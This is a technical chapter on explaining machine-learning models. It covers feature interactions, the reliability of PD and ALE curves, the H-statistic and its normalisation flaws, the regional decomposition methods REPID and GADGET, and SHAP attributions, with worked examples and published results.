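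The width of the intervals affects the result. In a wide interval, a curved effect looks like variation between cases. If the output is 4x², for example, the slope is 8x, and a single interval from 0 to 1 gives a standard deviation of the slopes of about 2.3, although every case has the same curve. Very narrow intervals contain too few cases for a reliable estimate. RHALE chooses the widths automatically, using wide intervals where the slopes are nearly constant and narrower ones where they change.

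Gkolemis and colleagues trained a neural network on about 15,600 records of house prices in California. On average, its predictions fell with latitude and rose with median income. The sizes of both effects varied considerably, especially for latitude, but their directions were almost always the same. The average was therefore a good guide to the direction of each effect, but a weaker one to its size.

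The standard deviation measures how much the effects vary but does not identify the interacting feature, and an analyst can't follow one case from interval to interval as on an ICE plot. Using slopes can also hide an interaction. In the same simulation, the effect of X₂ reverses when X₃ crosses zero, yet Gkolemis and colleagues report no average effect and no spread for X₃, and conclude that it is unrelated to the output.

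That conclusion is wrong, because moving X₃ from below zero to above it changes the expected outcome by 10 X₂, which can be anything from −10 to 10. The change is a jump, so the slope is zero on both sides of it. Goldstein and colleagues found the interaction in their fitted model because the ICE curves for X₃ moved in different directions between about −0.025 and 0.025. Ordinary ALE uses differences across whole intervals, and these would also show the jump if the analyst reported their spread as well as their mean.

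### How accurate the estimated averages are

PD and ALE curves are themselves estimates, based on a limited number of cases and a model that may be wrong. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, divided their error into bias, variation from training the model on different data, and variation from the cases used to compute the curve. For PD, they show that the last of these depends on the ICE curves. If we subtract each curve's own mean, then for a given model

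estimation variance of PD at v = (1/n) × variance of the centred ICE curves at v

Interactions make the average noisier as well as less representative. Without interactions, all the centred curves are identical, so a single case is enough to draw the shape of the partial dependence (PD) curve. For accumulated local effects (ALE) with K intervals and n cases, the variance is roughly proportional to K/n, because each interval uses only the cases that fall within it.

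The researchers tested this on data simulated from three known formulas, so they could compare each curve with the true one. They fitted boosted trees and sums of smooth curves with pairwise interactions to samples of 1,250 and 10,000 cases. They trained one version of each model to predict well and another to overfit, that is, to fit noise in the training data. They computed the curves from the training data, from a held-out fifth of the data, or by cross-validation. Cross-validation averages the curves from five models, with each curve computed on cases that its model had not seen. They repeated every combination 30 times.

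The table gives the total variance of the curves for one interacting feature, using boosted trees and 1,250 cases. Lower numbers mean more stable curves.

| Curve and model | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, well-tuned model | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| PD, overfitted model | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| ALE, well-tuned model | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| ALE, overfitted model | 1.025 | 4.660 | 0.657 |

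ALE was less stable in every comparison, particularly on held-out data. Holding out a fifth of 1,250 cases gives 250, which leaves only two or three for each of about 100 intervals. Heiß and colleagues found that computing curves from the training data introduced negligible bias for PD, and that the larger sample usually mattered more. Cross-validation helped most when the model had overfitted.

The features in that table were independent. In another setting, where two features had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking reversed. For well-tuned boosted trees and 1,250 cases, the mean squared error on the training data was 0.281 for PD and 0.016 for ALE. For the smooth-curve model, the errors were only 0.005 and 0.002. The difference is likely due to extrapolation. The smooth-curve model could represent the true formula and extend it into regions without data, which boosted trees cannot do reliably.

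These results favour ALE for strongly correlated features when each interval contains enough cases, and PD for small samples of roughly independent features. The study did not include neural networks or data with many features. It measured how close each estimated average came to the true average, not how well that average describes individual cases.

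## Measuring interaction strength with the H-statistic

An ICE plot shows that a feature's effect varies, but the reader has to judge by eye how much it varies and guess which other feature causes the variation. Friedman and Popescu proposed a family of measures, called H-statistics, for both tasks. Each one measures how much of the model's variation a sum of separate PD functions does not explain.

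### A pair of features, or one feature against the rest

To measure the interaction between features 1 and 2, an analyst needs the two ordinary curves, PD₁ and PD₂, and the surface PD₁₂, which is the model's mean output when the analyst sets both features at once. After shifting all three so that their means over the data are zero, the statistic is

H₁₂² = Σ [ PD₁₂(xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂) − PD₁(xᵢ₁) − PD₂(xᵢ₂) ]² / Σ PD₁₂(xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂)²

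Both sums run over the cases, and xᵢ₁ and xᵢ₂ are the values of the two features in case i. The bracket contains what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects. Squaring it prevents positive and negative remainders from cancelling. The denominator is the total variation of the surface, so H₁₂² is the share of that variation left unexplained by the separate effects.

The second version compares feature 1 with all the other features together:

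H₁² = Σ [ f(xᵢ) − PD₁(xᵢ₁) − PD₋₁(cᵢ) ]² / Σ f(xᵢ)²

Here f(xᵢ) is the prediction for case i, also centred on zero, and cᵢ stands for the case's other features. PD₋₁(cᵢ) is the mean prediction for the case as feature 1 varies, or the mean height of its ICE curve. Subtracting PD₋₁(cᵢ) centres the curve, and subtracting PD₁ then gives its distance from the average centred curve. H₁² is therefore the spread of the centred ICE curves, measured at each case's actual value of feature 1, as a share of the variance of the predictions. It includes interactions between feature 1 and any number of other features.

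In the balanced product model f = x₁x₂, both PD curves are zero and the PD surface is x₁x₂, which is always 1 or −1. With n cases, the numerator and denominator of H₁₂² both equal n, so the statistic is 1. The one-against-all version is also 1, because f is x₁x₂ and both PD functions in its bracket are zero. Since both curves are flat and H² is 1, the whole joint effect is interaction.

The statistic also corrects the misleading ranking in the simulation with opposite slopes, where PD curves rank the nearly irrelevant X₁ first. For the simulation's formula without noise, the one-against-all H² is 0 for X₁ and 0.998 for both X₂ and X₃.

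H², like a main effect, depends on the background distribution. For f = x₁x₂, it equals the share of the variance due to the interaction, so it falls as the values of x₂ become less balanced.

Some software reports H and some reports its square. The R package hstats lists H², while the function *interact.gbm* (Ridgeway, 2019) returns H. An H of 0.2, or an H² of 0.04, means the interaction accounts for 4% of the joint variation. Herbinger and colleagues point out that nobody has established which values count as high or low.

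### Interactions that pairs cannot show

The pairwise statistic starts from a surface that is itself an average over all the remaining features, so an interaction can cancel before the calculation begins. Take f = x₁x₂x₃, with three independent features that are each equally often −1 and 1. For any fixed x₁ and x₂, the output is x₁x₂ in half of the cases and −x₁x₂ in the other half, so

PD₁₂(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 × x₁x₂ + 0.5 × (−x₁x₂) = 0

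The same happens for the other two pairs, so every pairwise H² is 0/0, which is undefined. Features are rarely perfectly balanced in a random sample, so software will usually divide one tiny sampling error by another and return a meaningless number. The one-against-all statistic uses f(xᵢ) without averaging over x₂ and x₃, and it equals 1 for all three features.

To find out whether three features interact jointly, Friedman and Popescu compare the three-feature PD function with everything that single features and pairs can explain:

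H₁₂₃² = Σ [ PD₁₂₃ − PD₁₂ − PD₁₃ − PD₂₃ + PD₁ + PD₂ + PD₃ ]² / Σ PD₁₂₃²

The single-feature terms have plus signs because each main effect appears in two of the three pairwise surfaces. Subtracting all three surfaces removes it twice, so the formula adds it back once. The table gives the three versions for several models with balanced, independent features.

| Model | Pairwise, H₁₂² | One against all, H₁² | Three-way, H₁₂₃² |
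|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row is more dangerous in practice. A quarter of the variance comes from the three-way interaction, but all three pairs score exactly 0, so someone who checks only the pairs could conclude that the model is additive.

*A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) reports H for all six pairs of inputs to a neural network that predicts how much sunlight snow reflects. The highest value is 0.18, and the paper concludes that the network's effects are mainly additive. That may well be true, but the six pairwise values cannot establish it because they do not measure interactions among three or more inputs. Four one-against-all values, one per input, would also cover those interactions.

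Checking every set of features directly soon becomes impractical. With p features there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs and p(p − 1)(p − 2)/6 triples:

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (the bike network) | 55 | 165 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 1,000 (the words of a long prompt) | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Each surface also takes many predictions to compute: n² for n cases with n background cases each, or a million for 1,000 cases. Analysts therefore often use a small random sample, but *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) warns that this can make the estimate unstable.

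Friedman and Popescu avoid most of the search by first computing the one-against-all statistic for each feature. They then look for partners only among the features with high scores, and test triples only where a feature has several partners. They tested this procedure on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, 92 of which had no effect. The underlying formula contained one three-way interaction, one two-way interaction and three additive features. The procedure recovered this structure and found no evidence of other interactions.

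On the Boston housing data, the same procedure gave strong evidence of interactions for five features, including the number of rooms and air pollution. The age of the homes was not among them, although Goldstein and colleagues found that its ICE curves diverged. The two teams used different models, which may explain why their results differ.

### The effect of the division

The pairwise H² is a share of the pair's own joint variation, so it does not show whether that variation is large or small. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, give an example that shows both consequences. With balanced, independent features, let

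f = 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄

where ε is a very small number, such as 0.001. The surface for x₁ and x₂ has a variance of 100 from the main effect and 1 from the interaction, so H₁₂² is 1/101, or about 0.01. The surface for x₃ and x₄ is almost flat, but all of its variation is interaction, so H₃₄² is 1. The pair that changes the output by a thousandth ranks far above the pair that changes it by 1. Shrinking ε further makes no difference until it reaches exactly zero, when the ratio becomes undefined.

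In general, if M is the variance from a pair's two main effects and D is the variance from its interaction,

H² = D / (M + D) = 1 / (1 + M/D)

A weaker interaction therefore ranks above a stronger one whenever its ratio M/D is smaller. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) demonstrated the same dependence in *REPID*, using a simulated model in which x₂ interacts equally with x₁ and x₃. When they cut the main effect of x₁ to a tenth of its size, H for x₁ and x₂ rose, though the interaction had not changed. For their formula, H² rises from 0.14 to 0.25.

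Models fitted to noisy data contain many faint patterns of this kind. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, simulated data from

Y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

and included five more features, x₆ to x₁₀, that had no effect. The only interaction is between x₁ and x₂. In their boosted-tree model, the two pairs with the highest H were x₈ with x₉ and x₇ with x₁₀, and the statistic did not pick out the true pair. Ridgeway's manual page for the software they used warns of this problem: when main effects are weak, the estimate is unstable.

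A simple remedy is to leave out the denominator. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, use the square root of the mean squared remainder:

unnormalised H₁₂ = √( (1/n) × Σ [ PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂ ]² )

The unnormalised H-statistic is in the units of the prediction, such as rentals per hour. In a test with a random forest fitted to 1,000 cases from the formula Greenwell and colleagues used, the usual H showed many strong interactions among the irrelevant features. Most of these disappeared in the unnormalised version. The pair of features that truly interact stood out in both versions.

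Gao and Sun measured the benefit of removing the denominator from H² on twelve functions with known interactions, using 10,000 cases and 32 repetitions for each. They ranked all feature pairs in the same boosted-tree models with and without the denominator. The share of truly interacting pairs that ranked in the top 15 rose from 0.48 with the denominator to 0.88 without it, about the same as with a Shapley-based score designed for trees. Of the false pairs in the top 15 by H², 88% consisted of two irrelevant features.

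Friedman and Popescu anticipated part of this problem. They designed the pairwise statistic to test whether an interaction is present, and suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model instead if the aim is to find influential interactions. That variance is the same for every pair, so dividing by it gives the same ranking as not dividing at all. The one-against-all version already divides by it, so its ranking of features does not have this problem.

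With the original division, H² is still useful to someone about to publish two PD curves, because it gives the share of the joint effect that the curves omit. It is a poor tool for searching through hundreds of pairs.

### Comparing with chance and with a second model

An analyst also needs to know what values of H to expect from noise alone. Friedman and Popescu create artificial datasets without interactions, train the model on each one, and compute H. Goldstein and colleagues later created datasets without interactions for their visual test too. The computed values form the null distribution, the distribution of H when no interaction exists. Friedman and Popescu report how far the value of H from the real data exceeds the mean of that distribution.

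This works well for a few features but poorly for a long list of pairs. With 100 artificial datasets, the strongest possible result is that the real value exceeds all 100, which has a 1 in 101 probability by chance. About 12 of 1,225 pairs would do so by luck. When Gao and Sun corrected for the number of pairs, the test kept none in any of 440 runs. They calculate that keeping three of the 1,225 pairs would take about 63,000 refits, or five days on their graphics processor. Assuming a bell-shaped null distribution avoids the extra refits, but in a simulation with three true interactions it produced lists averaging 74 pairs.

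Their own method, LENS, replaces the artificial data with a second real model:

1. Split the cases into three parts, and train two models with the same algorithm on the first two parts.
2. In the first model, compute the PD surface of each pair on a grid of values and subtract both main effects. This leaves a table of remainders, r.
3. Compute the corresponding table, s, in the second model, using the third part of the data as the background.
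4. Calculate the replication ratio, Σ rs / Σ r², where the sums run over the cells of the table, weighted by how common their values are.
5. Keep the pair if the second model reproduces enough of the pattern, after a correction for the number of pairs.

The ratio is 1 if the second model has the same pattern and near 0 if its pattern is unrelated. The noise is independent between the two samples, so on average it adds nothing to the sum of products.

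Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine features, which form 36 pairs. In the first of five random splits, the strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. On average over all five splits, the second model reproduced 90% of the interaction with brand and 10% of the interaction with region.

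This may be because new cars of one brand had a much higher claim rate in the records, a difference large enough for both models to learn. They had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. Each model had also learned a separate correction for each region, but from relatively few new cars, and the two models' corrections mostly did not match.

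Two models trained with the same algorithm can make the same small systematic errors, so LENS also requires a reproduced pattern to reach a minimum size, including at least 2% of the spread of the predictions. In simulations with 1,225 pairs and no interactions, LENS with neural networks returned an average of 403 false pairs without the 2% rule and none with it. The rule can also exclude real interactions. On ten benchmark functions, LENS with boosted trees returned no false pairs but found only 62% of the true ones, mostly missing weak interactions. Because LENS starts from averaged surfaces, it would also miss the interaction in f = x₁x₂x₃.

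### Correlated features and interactions in the world

When two features are strongly correlated, the data may not determine whether they interact. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a mean of zero and are nearly equal in every case. The models f = x₁² and f = x₁x₂ then make almost the same predictions for real cases, but H₁₂² is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can therefore contain substantial interactions that are absent from the process that generated the data.

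Correlation between features also distorts the calculation, because PD uses combinations of values that never occur. In the simulation by Inglis and colleagues, a correlation of about 0.92 between x₄ and x₅ led to a moderate measured interaction between them, although the formula contained none. Removing the denominator did not help. In *REPID*, a correlation of about 0.9 instead lowered the H of a real interaction by increasing the variation in the denominator.

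Correlation between features can even push H² above 1. Take f = (x₁ − x₂)², where the two features are again nearly equal. The model's output is close to zero for all real cases, so the denominator is tiny. But each PD curve combines each value of one feature with every value of the other, so it rises steeply towards both ends of the feature's range. Subtracting these curves from the joint PD surface leaves a remainder much larger than the surface itself.

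A second model does not solve this problem. Gao and Sun simulated one true interaction and added noisy copies of both features, with a correlation of 0.9. In 19 of 20 runs with boosted trees and 50 features, LENS returned the true pair and two false pairs involving the copies. The false pairs replicated because both models had learned to use the copies. Neural networks relied on the copies much less, and LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs across three numbers of features.

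Testing predictions on new data gives better evidence about the world. For the insurance data, Gao and Sun started with an additive model and added the pairs that LENS had kept, 12 on average. This closed 45% of the accuracy gap on unseen policies between the additive model and the boosted trees. Adding all 36 pairs closed about half. The rest of the gap may come from interactions among three or more features, or from the deliberately simple way they added the pairs.

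In two credit datasets, the boosted trees predicted no better than an additive model, and adding all 253 feature pairs made the additive model's predictions worse. LENS kept about two pairs in one dataset and five in the other. Most of the interactions in those models therefore didn't help predict who would repay. They still changed the scores of individual applicants, so an auditor would need to measure them.

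## Dividing the data into regions where the average holds

One PD curve can hide an interaction, while a plot of several thousand ICE curves is too crowded to read. A compromise is to divide the cases into a few groups, each containing curves of nearly the same shape, and draw one average curve per group. This only helps if a reader can tell which cases belong to each group, so most methods define the groups by simple rules about the features, such as "working day" or "older than 32". Researchers call a group defined this way a region.

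### How REPID finds the regions

REPID, which Herbinger and colleagues introduced in the paper of that name, finds the rules with a decision tree. An ordinary decision tree splits the data so that the outcomes within each group are similar. REPID instead makes the shapes of the ICE curves similar:

1. Compute the ICE curves of the feature under study at a grid of values v₁, …, v_m, and subtract each curve's own mean.
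2. Measure the spread of the curves in a group G by adding up their squared distances from the group's mean curve:

   R(G) = Σ over cases i in G, Σ over grid values v, of [ centred ICEᵢ(v) − mean centred ICE of G at v ]²

3. Try every possible split on every other feature, and add up R for the two groups that result.
4. Keep the split with the smallest total.
5. Repeat the search inside each new group.

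The search stops when the groups become too small, the tree reaches a maximum depth or a new split brings too little improvement compared with the previous one. Centred curves differ only through interactions, so R(G) is zero when the feature has no interactions left inside the group. The group's average then has the same shape as every curve in it.

The simulation with opposite slopes, where the PD curve for X₂ is flat, illustrates the procedure. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, exactly half with X₃ ≥ 0, and the grid values are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Without noise, the centred curve for X₂ at grid value v is 5v if X₃ ≥ 0 and −5v otherwise. The mean curve is zero, so each case adds 25 × (1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1) = 62.5 to the spread.

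| Split | Total spread afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 62,500 |
| X₁ at 0 | about 62,500 |
| X₃ at 0.5 | about 41,700 |
| X₃ at 0 | 0 |

Splitting on X₁ achieves nothing, because both groups still contain the two slopes in equal numbers. Splitting on X₃ at 0.5 separates some of the rising curves but leaves the others mixed with the falling ones. Splitting on X₃ at 0 gives two regions whose averages are straight lines with slopes of −5 and +5.

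Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on a harder version, in which the slope of one feature was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on two other features. They drew 500 cases from this formula and fitted a random forest to them. The average slope is 4, which is wrong for all four groups. REPID split first on the feature with the stronger interaction, which removed 83.5% of the spread, and then split both branches on the other feature. The three splits together removed 97.5%.

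### One set of regions for several features

REPID handles one feature at a time, so a model with ten features can produce ten different sets of regions. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger and colleagues extended REPID into a method called GADGET, which adds up the spreads of all the features under study and chooses the split that reduces this total most. All the features then share the same regions. If no interactions remain, the model inside each region is a sum of separate curves, one per feature.

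GADGET also works with other kinds of effect. For ALE, it compares the slopes of different cases within each interval. For SHAP dependence plots, it compares SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features.

The researchers applied GADGET to the small neural network mentioned earlier, whose PD curve is nearly flat although its true slopes are −3 and +3. One split at −0.003, very close to the true boundary of 0, removed 98.6% of the spread for that feature. The slopes in the two regions were about −2.9 and +2.9.

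Most of the other tests used different types of model. The table lists the two papers' results on real data. "Spread removed" is the reduction in R over all the features under study.

| Data | Model | Features under study | Main split features | Spread removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | Neural network, 20 hidden units | Longitude | Latitude, distance from the ocean | 67% |
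| Titanic passengers | Random forest | Age | Sex, ticket class, fare | 64% |
| Diabetes | Support vector machine | Skin fold thickness | Blood glucose | 49% |
| Bike rentals | Random forest | Hour, working day | Working day | 88% |
| Recidivism risk | Support vector machine | All five | Age, prior crimes | 86% |

In the Californian network, predicted prices fell from west to east in the north but rose in the south, outside the inland areas. The effects cancelled more completely in the diabetes example, where the PD curve for skin fold thickness was flat, as if the measurement had no effect on the predicted risk. Among women with high blood glucose, the risk first rose with thickness and then fell. Among those with lower glucose and at most five pregnancies, it fell slightly up to about 20 mm and then rose. Half of the spread remained after the splits, so these regional curves are still rough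 summaries.

### Predicted risk of reoffending

The recidivism example uses data that the news organisation ProPublica collected about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Herbinger and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which is not a neural network, on 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants. The model predicted whether a defendant's risk category was high or low from age, number of prior crimes, ethnicity, gender and whether the charge was a felony.

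On average, the predicted risk fell with age and rose steeply with the number of prior crimes, up to about ten. It was slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and slightly higher for women than for men. The ICE curves varied widely around these averages.

GADGET split the defendants at an age of about 32 and then by whether they had more than four prior crimes. The four regions showed two things that the overall curves had hidden:

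- Among defendants with few prior crimes, the predicted risk dropped quickly with age and was low after 32. Among those with more than four, it declined only slowly.
- Ethnicity and gender made little difference for older defendants with few prior crimes or for younger ones with many. They made a larger difference for older defendants with many prior crimes and for younger ones with few.

The overall averages understated the differences by ethnicity and gender in two of the regions because they also included regions where the differences were small. Averaging diluted the differences but did not cancel them out. One likely reason the differences vary by region is that predicted risk has a floor and a ceiling. A young defendant with many prior crimes is already near the top of the scale, so no other feature can add much.

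An auditor who looked only at the overall curves might have concluded that ethnicity hardly mattered to the model. The regional curves show where to look more closely but do not establish how COMPAS itself works, because the researchers had no access to the commercial tool and analysed their own model of its risk categories instead.

### Choosing which features to include

An analyst has to decide which features to study and which to use for splitting. Including every feature takes longer and gives the search more chances to split on noise. Herbinger and colleagues propose a screening procedure called PINT, which shuffles the outcomes among the cases, retrains the model and measures the spread of every feature's curves. After 100 or 200 repetitions, it keeps the features whose spread in the original model exceeds 95% of the values from the shuffled data.

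Shuffling removes all effects, including main effects, whereas the artificial data for the H-statistic keep the additive ones. The researchers therefore call PINT a detection procedure and not a formal test. It performed well in a simulation with one interaction and a near-copy of one of the interacting features. With support vector machines, GADGET without screening also split on the copy. With PINT screening, it split only on features that truly interacted, although PINT missed one of these in a few runs with ALE.

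PINT had more false alarms when a near-copy of one part of an interaction made the interaction easier to learn. In one simulation, the outcome depended on x₁ multiplied by an exponential function of x₂, and a third feature was almost equal to that exponential. The model could simply multiply x₁ by the third feature, and PINT often marked the third feature as interacting. That is wrong about the process that generated the data, but it may correctly describe the model.

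Screening can also remove a useful feature. For the bike data, PINT kept only hour and working day. When the researchers added temperature, GADGET divided the working days by temperature and removed a further 15% of the spread in the curves for hour. The spread in the curves for temperature hardly changed.

### Clustering the curves first

An older method, *VINE* (Britton, 2019), works in the opposite order. It first groups ICE curves with similar slopes, without using the values of the other features. For each cluster, it then fits a decision tree with a single split to find the rule that best separates that cluster's cases from all the others. Finally, it merges clusters whose rules use the same feature and direction and nearly the same threshold.

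Britton tested this on boosted-tree models of three datasets, including the bike rentals. Between 60% and 66% of the rules used one of the three strongest interaction partners, as measured by the H-statistic, compared with 23% to 30% for features chosen at random. Predictions that combined the cluster curves also matched the models more closely than predictions from PD curves alone.

But a simple rule can't always describe the cases whose curves look alike. Herbinger and colleagues ran VINE on their simulation with four slopes. With two clusters, it separated the cases sensibly by the stronger partner. When it started with five clusters and merged them into three, some groups still mixed curves of clearly different shapes, so their averages again misrepresented the individual cases. Merging compares only the rules, so it can combine clusters whose curves differ.

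VINE's rules can also overlap or leave gaps. When Britton used them for prediction, some cases matched several rules and others matched none. A tree avoids this because it assigns each case to exactly one region. The comparison by Herbinger and colleagues is only one simulation, run by the developers of a competing method, but the overlap follows from how VINE builds its rules.

### Interactions that no single split reveals

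REPID's search is greedy, meaning it chooses the best split at each step without considering later splits. This works when each correct split brings some improvement of its own. Herbinger and colleagues simulated a feature with five different slopes, where the feature it interacted with in each branch depended on the previous split. In 30 repetitions with boosted trees, GADGET with PD always made the correct first split and made the correct second-level splits in 90% of runs.

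The search fails on the three-way product f = x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is equally often −1 and 1. The centred curve for x₁ is v·x₂x₃, so its slope is 1 when x₂ and x₃ have the same sign and −1 when they differ. If we split on x₂, the slopes in the group with x₂ = 1 equal x₃, so half are 1 and half are −1. The other group has the same mixture, and so do both groups after a split on x₃. No single split reduces the spread, although splitting on both features would remove it.

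A rule that requires a minimum improvement therefore stops the search before the first split. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), which builds models from similar trees, requires each split to reduce a group's heterogeneity by at least 5%, so it would not split this product at all. Without a minimum, sampling error determines the first split. If the data include ten irrelevant features that also take two values, the chance of splitting first on x₂ or x₃ is about 1 in 6.

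Herbinger and colleagues prove that GADGET eventually removes all the spread if the split features include every interacting partner. The proof assumes the search continues for as long as necessary, but in practice the stopping rules prevent this.

GADGET can still solve this example if the analyst studies all three features and allows splits on any of them. A split on x₂ leaves the curves for x₁ and x₃ as varied as before. But x₂ is now constant within each group, so the spread of its curves falls to zero and the total spread falls by a third. Splitting next on x₁ or x₃ removes the rest. An analyst who studies only x₁, as in REPID, does not get the first reduction.

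VINE has the reverse problem. It would perfectly cluster the curves for x₁ into those that rise and those that fall, but no rule with one split could describe either cluster better than chance.

Looking beyond the next split can help. In *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge each candidate split by the improvement after growing a further tree below it. They developed this method for trees that predict outcomes, but it would also detect the product, because a split on x₂ leads to a perfect second split on x₃. Growing the extra trees makes the search much slower, so they also trained a faster method to estimate the later gains.

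### How far to trust the regions

Small changes in the data can alter a decision tree. Herbinger and colleagues tested this by drawing 30 datasets, each with 2,000 cases and ten features, and refitting four types of model to each, none of them a neural network. The first split used the same feature in every run, at almost the same value. Lower splits varied more. For boosted trees, the most common feature at the second level appeared in 63% of runs in one branch and 77% in the other. Some of this variation may come from the models, which could have learned different interactions in different runs.

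Correlated features can make even the first split unreliable. Herbinger and colleagues repeated the simulation with slopes of −3 and +3, using 1,000 cases and several levels of correlation between the two interacting features. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET always split on the correct feature. At 0.9, with a neural network, it did so in all 30 runs using ALE but in only 70% using PD, probably because PD relies on the network's predictions for unrealistic combinations of values. When they replaced the network with an additive model that included the correct interaction, PD succeeded in 97% of runs.

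The exact boundaries also deserve caution. In the recidivism example, GADGET with SHAP values again split first on age, but then divided the defendants at 2.5 prior crimes instead of 4.5. A defendant with three prior crimes therefore counts as having many in this version and few in the other. The two versions removed almost the same share of the spread, 87% and 86%, so there is little reason in the data to prefer either.

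Some interactions have no natural boundary. In f = x₁x₂, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, the slope in x₁ changes gradually with x₂. Dividing the range of x₂ into two equal regions leaves 25% of the variance in that slope within the regions, and dividing it into four leaves about 6%. Herbinger and colleagues recommend a maximum depth of three to six splits, but a tree six splits deep can have 64 regions, which are hardly easier to read than the original curves.

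More regions also mean fewer cases in each. If a split halves the number of cases in a region, the new average is less noisy only if the variance of the centred curves within the region falls by more than half. The analyst usually chooses the splits and measures their success on the same cases, which makes the regions look better than they are. Checking the regions on new cases would give a fairer estimate.

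When a feature has almost no influence, its total spread is so small that a split can remove a large share of it by chance. The H-statistic has a similar problem with its denominator. Herbinger and colleagues suggest also requiring a minimum absolute reduction in spread.

When there are many features, an analyst has to filter them before splitting the data. Herbinger and colleagues studied a random forest that classified 4,601 emails as spam or not from 57 features. They first discarded 27 features whose ICE curves had nearly the same shape, then used PINT to reduce the remaining 30 to 12. GADGET divided the emails into five regions, which removed 67% of the spread for those 12 features. The filtering worked because most features had little or no interaction. With a language model, there may be no fixed set of columns to split on, because a prompt can contain a thousand words and the same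 word may have a different role in each prompt.

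## Attribution scores and how they share out interactions

A regional curve describes a group of cases, but people often want to know why a model made one prediction. Attribution scores credit each feature with part of that prediction. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP values, which adapt a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction and the model's mean output.

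### SHAP values for one prediction

To score one case, an analyst starts from the mean output over the background distribution and sets the features to the case's values one at a time, while the features not yet set continue to vary over the background. The analyst credits each feature with the change in mean output that results from setting it. If features interact, this change depends on the order, so a feature's SHAP value is its mean change over all possible orders.

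The mean outputs in this procedure are PD functions. For a model with p features, the SHAP value of feature 1 is

φ₁(x) = Σ w(W) × [ PD(W and 1) − PD(W) ], where w(W) = |W|! (p − |W| − 1)! / p!

The sum runs over every set W of the other features, including the empty set. PD(W) is the mean output with the features in W set to the case's values, and |W| is the number of features in W. The weight w(W) is the share of orders in which exactly the features in W come before feature 1. Lundberg and Lee originally define the averages over background cases that match x on the features already set. Those averages are hard to estimate, so in practice they assume the features are independent, which gives the PD functions above.

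Two features have only two possible orders, and the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½ × [ PD₁(x₁) − g₀ ] + ½ × [ f(x₁, x₂) − PD₂(x₂) ]

In the balanced model f = x₁x₂, the mean output g₀ and both PD curves are zero. At (1, 1) the prediction is 1, so x₁ gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, and x₂ gets the same. The additive model f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 also predicts 1 at that point. Its PD curves both equal 0.5 there, so x₁ gets ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. An analyst who saw only these scores could not tell whether the features act separately or only in combination. The models differ in other cases:

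| Case (x₁, x₂) | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in x₁x₂ | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

In the additive model, the score of x₁ depends only on x₁. In the product model, it changes sign with x₂.

A SHAP value is itself an average over the orders in which features are set, so effects can cancel within a single case, as *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) also points out. Take f = x₁ − 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), again with a balanced background. Setting x₁ first raises the mean output from 0 to 1, while setting it second lowers the mean output from 0 to −1. The SHAP value of x₁ is therefore 0, even though changing x₁ to −1 would move the prediction from −1 to 1.

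### Averaging the scores over cases

The functional ANOVA terms from earlier show what happens when analysts average SHAP values. In their paper on GADGET, Herbinger and colleagues use the fact that a SHAP value shares each interaction equally among the features involved. With three features,

φ₁ = g₁ + ½ g₁₂ + ½ g₁₃ + ⅓ g₁₂₃

If the features are independent and the analyst averages over the background cases, every term on the right averages to zero. The signed mean is then zero for every feature of every model, so it carries no information about importance. In the table above, all four columns of scores sum to zero, including those of the additive model.

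A signed mean is more useful when taken over cases with the same value of the feature. If the features are independent, this mean equals g₁, the centred PD curve, so it has the same weakness as PD. Among cases with x₁ = 1, the mean score of x₁ is 0.5 in the additive model and 0 in the product model.

The usual alternative is to average the absolute values, which prevents cancellation between cases. For the noise-free formula in the simulation with opposite slopes, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.1 for the nearly irrelevant X₁ and 1.25 each for X₂ and X₃.

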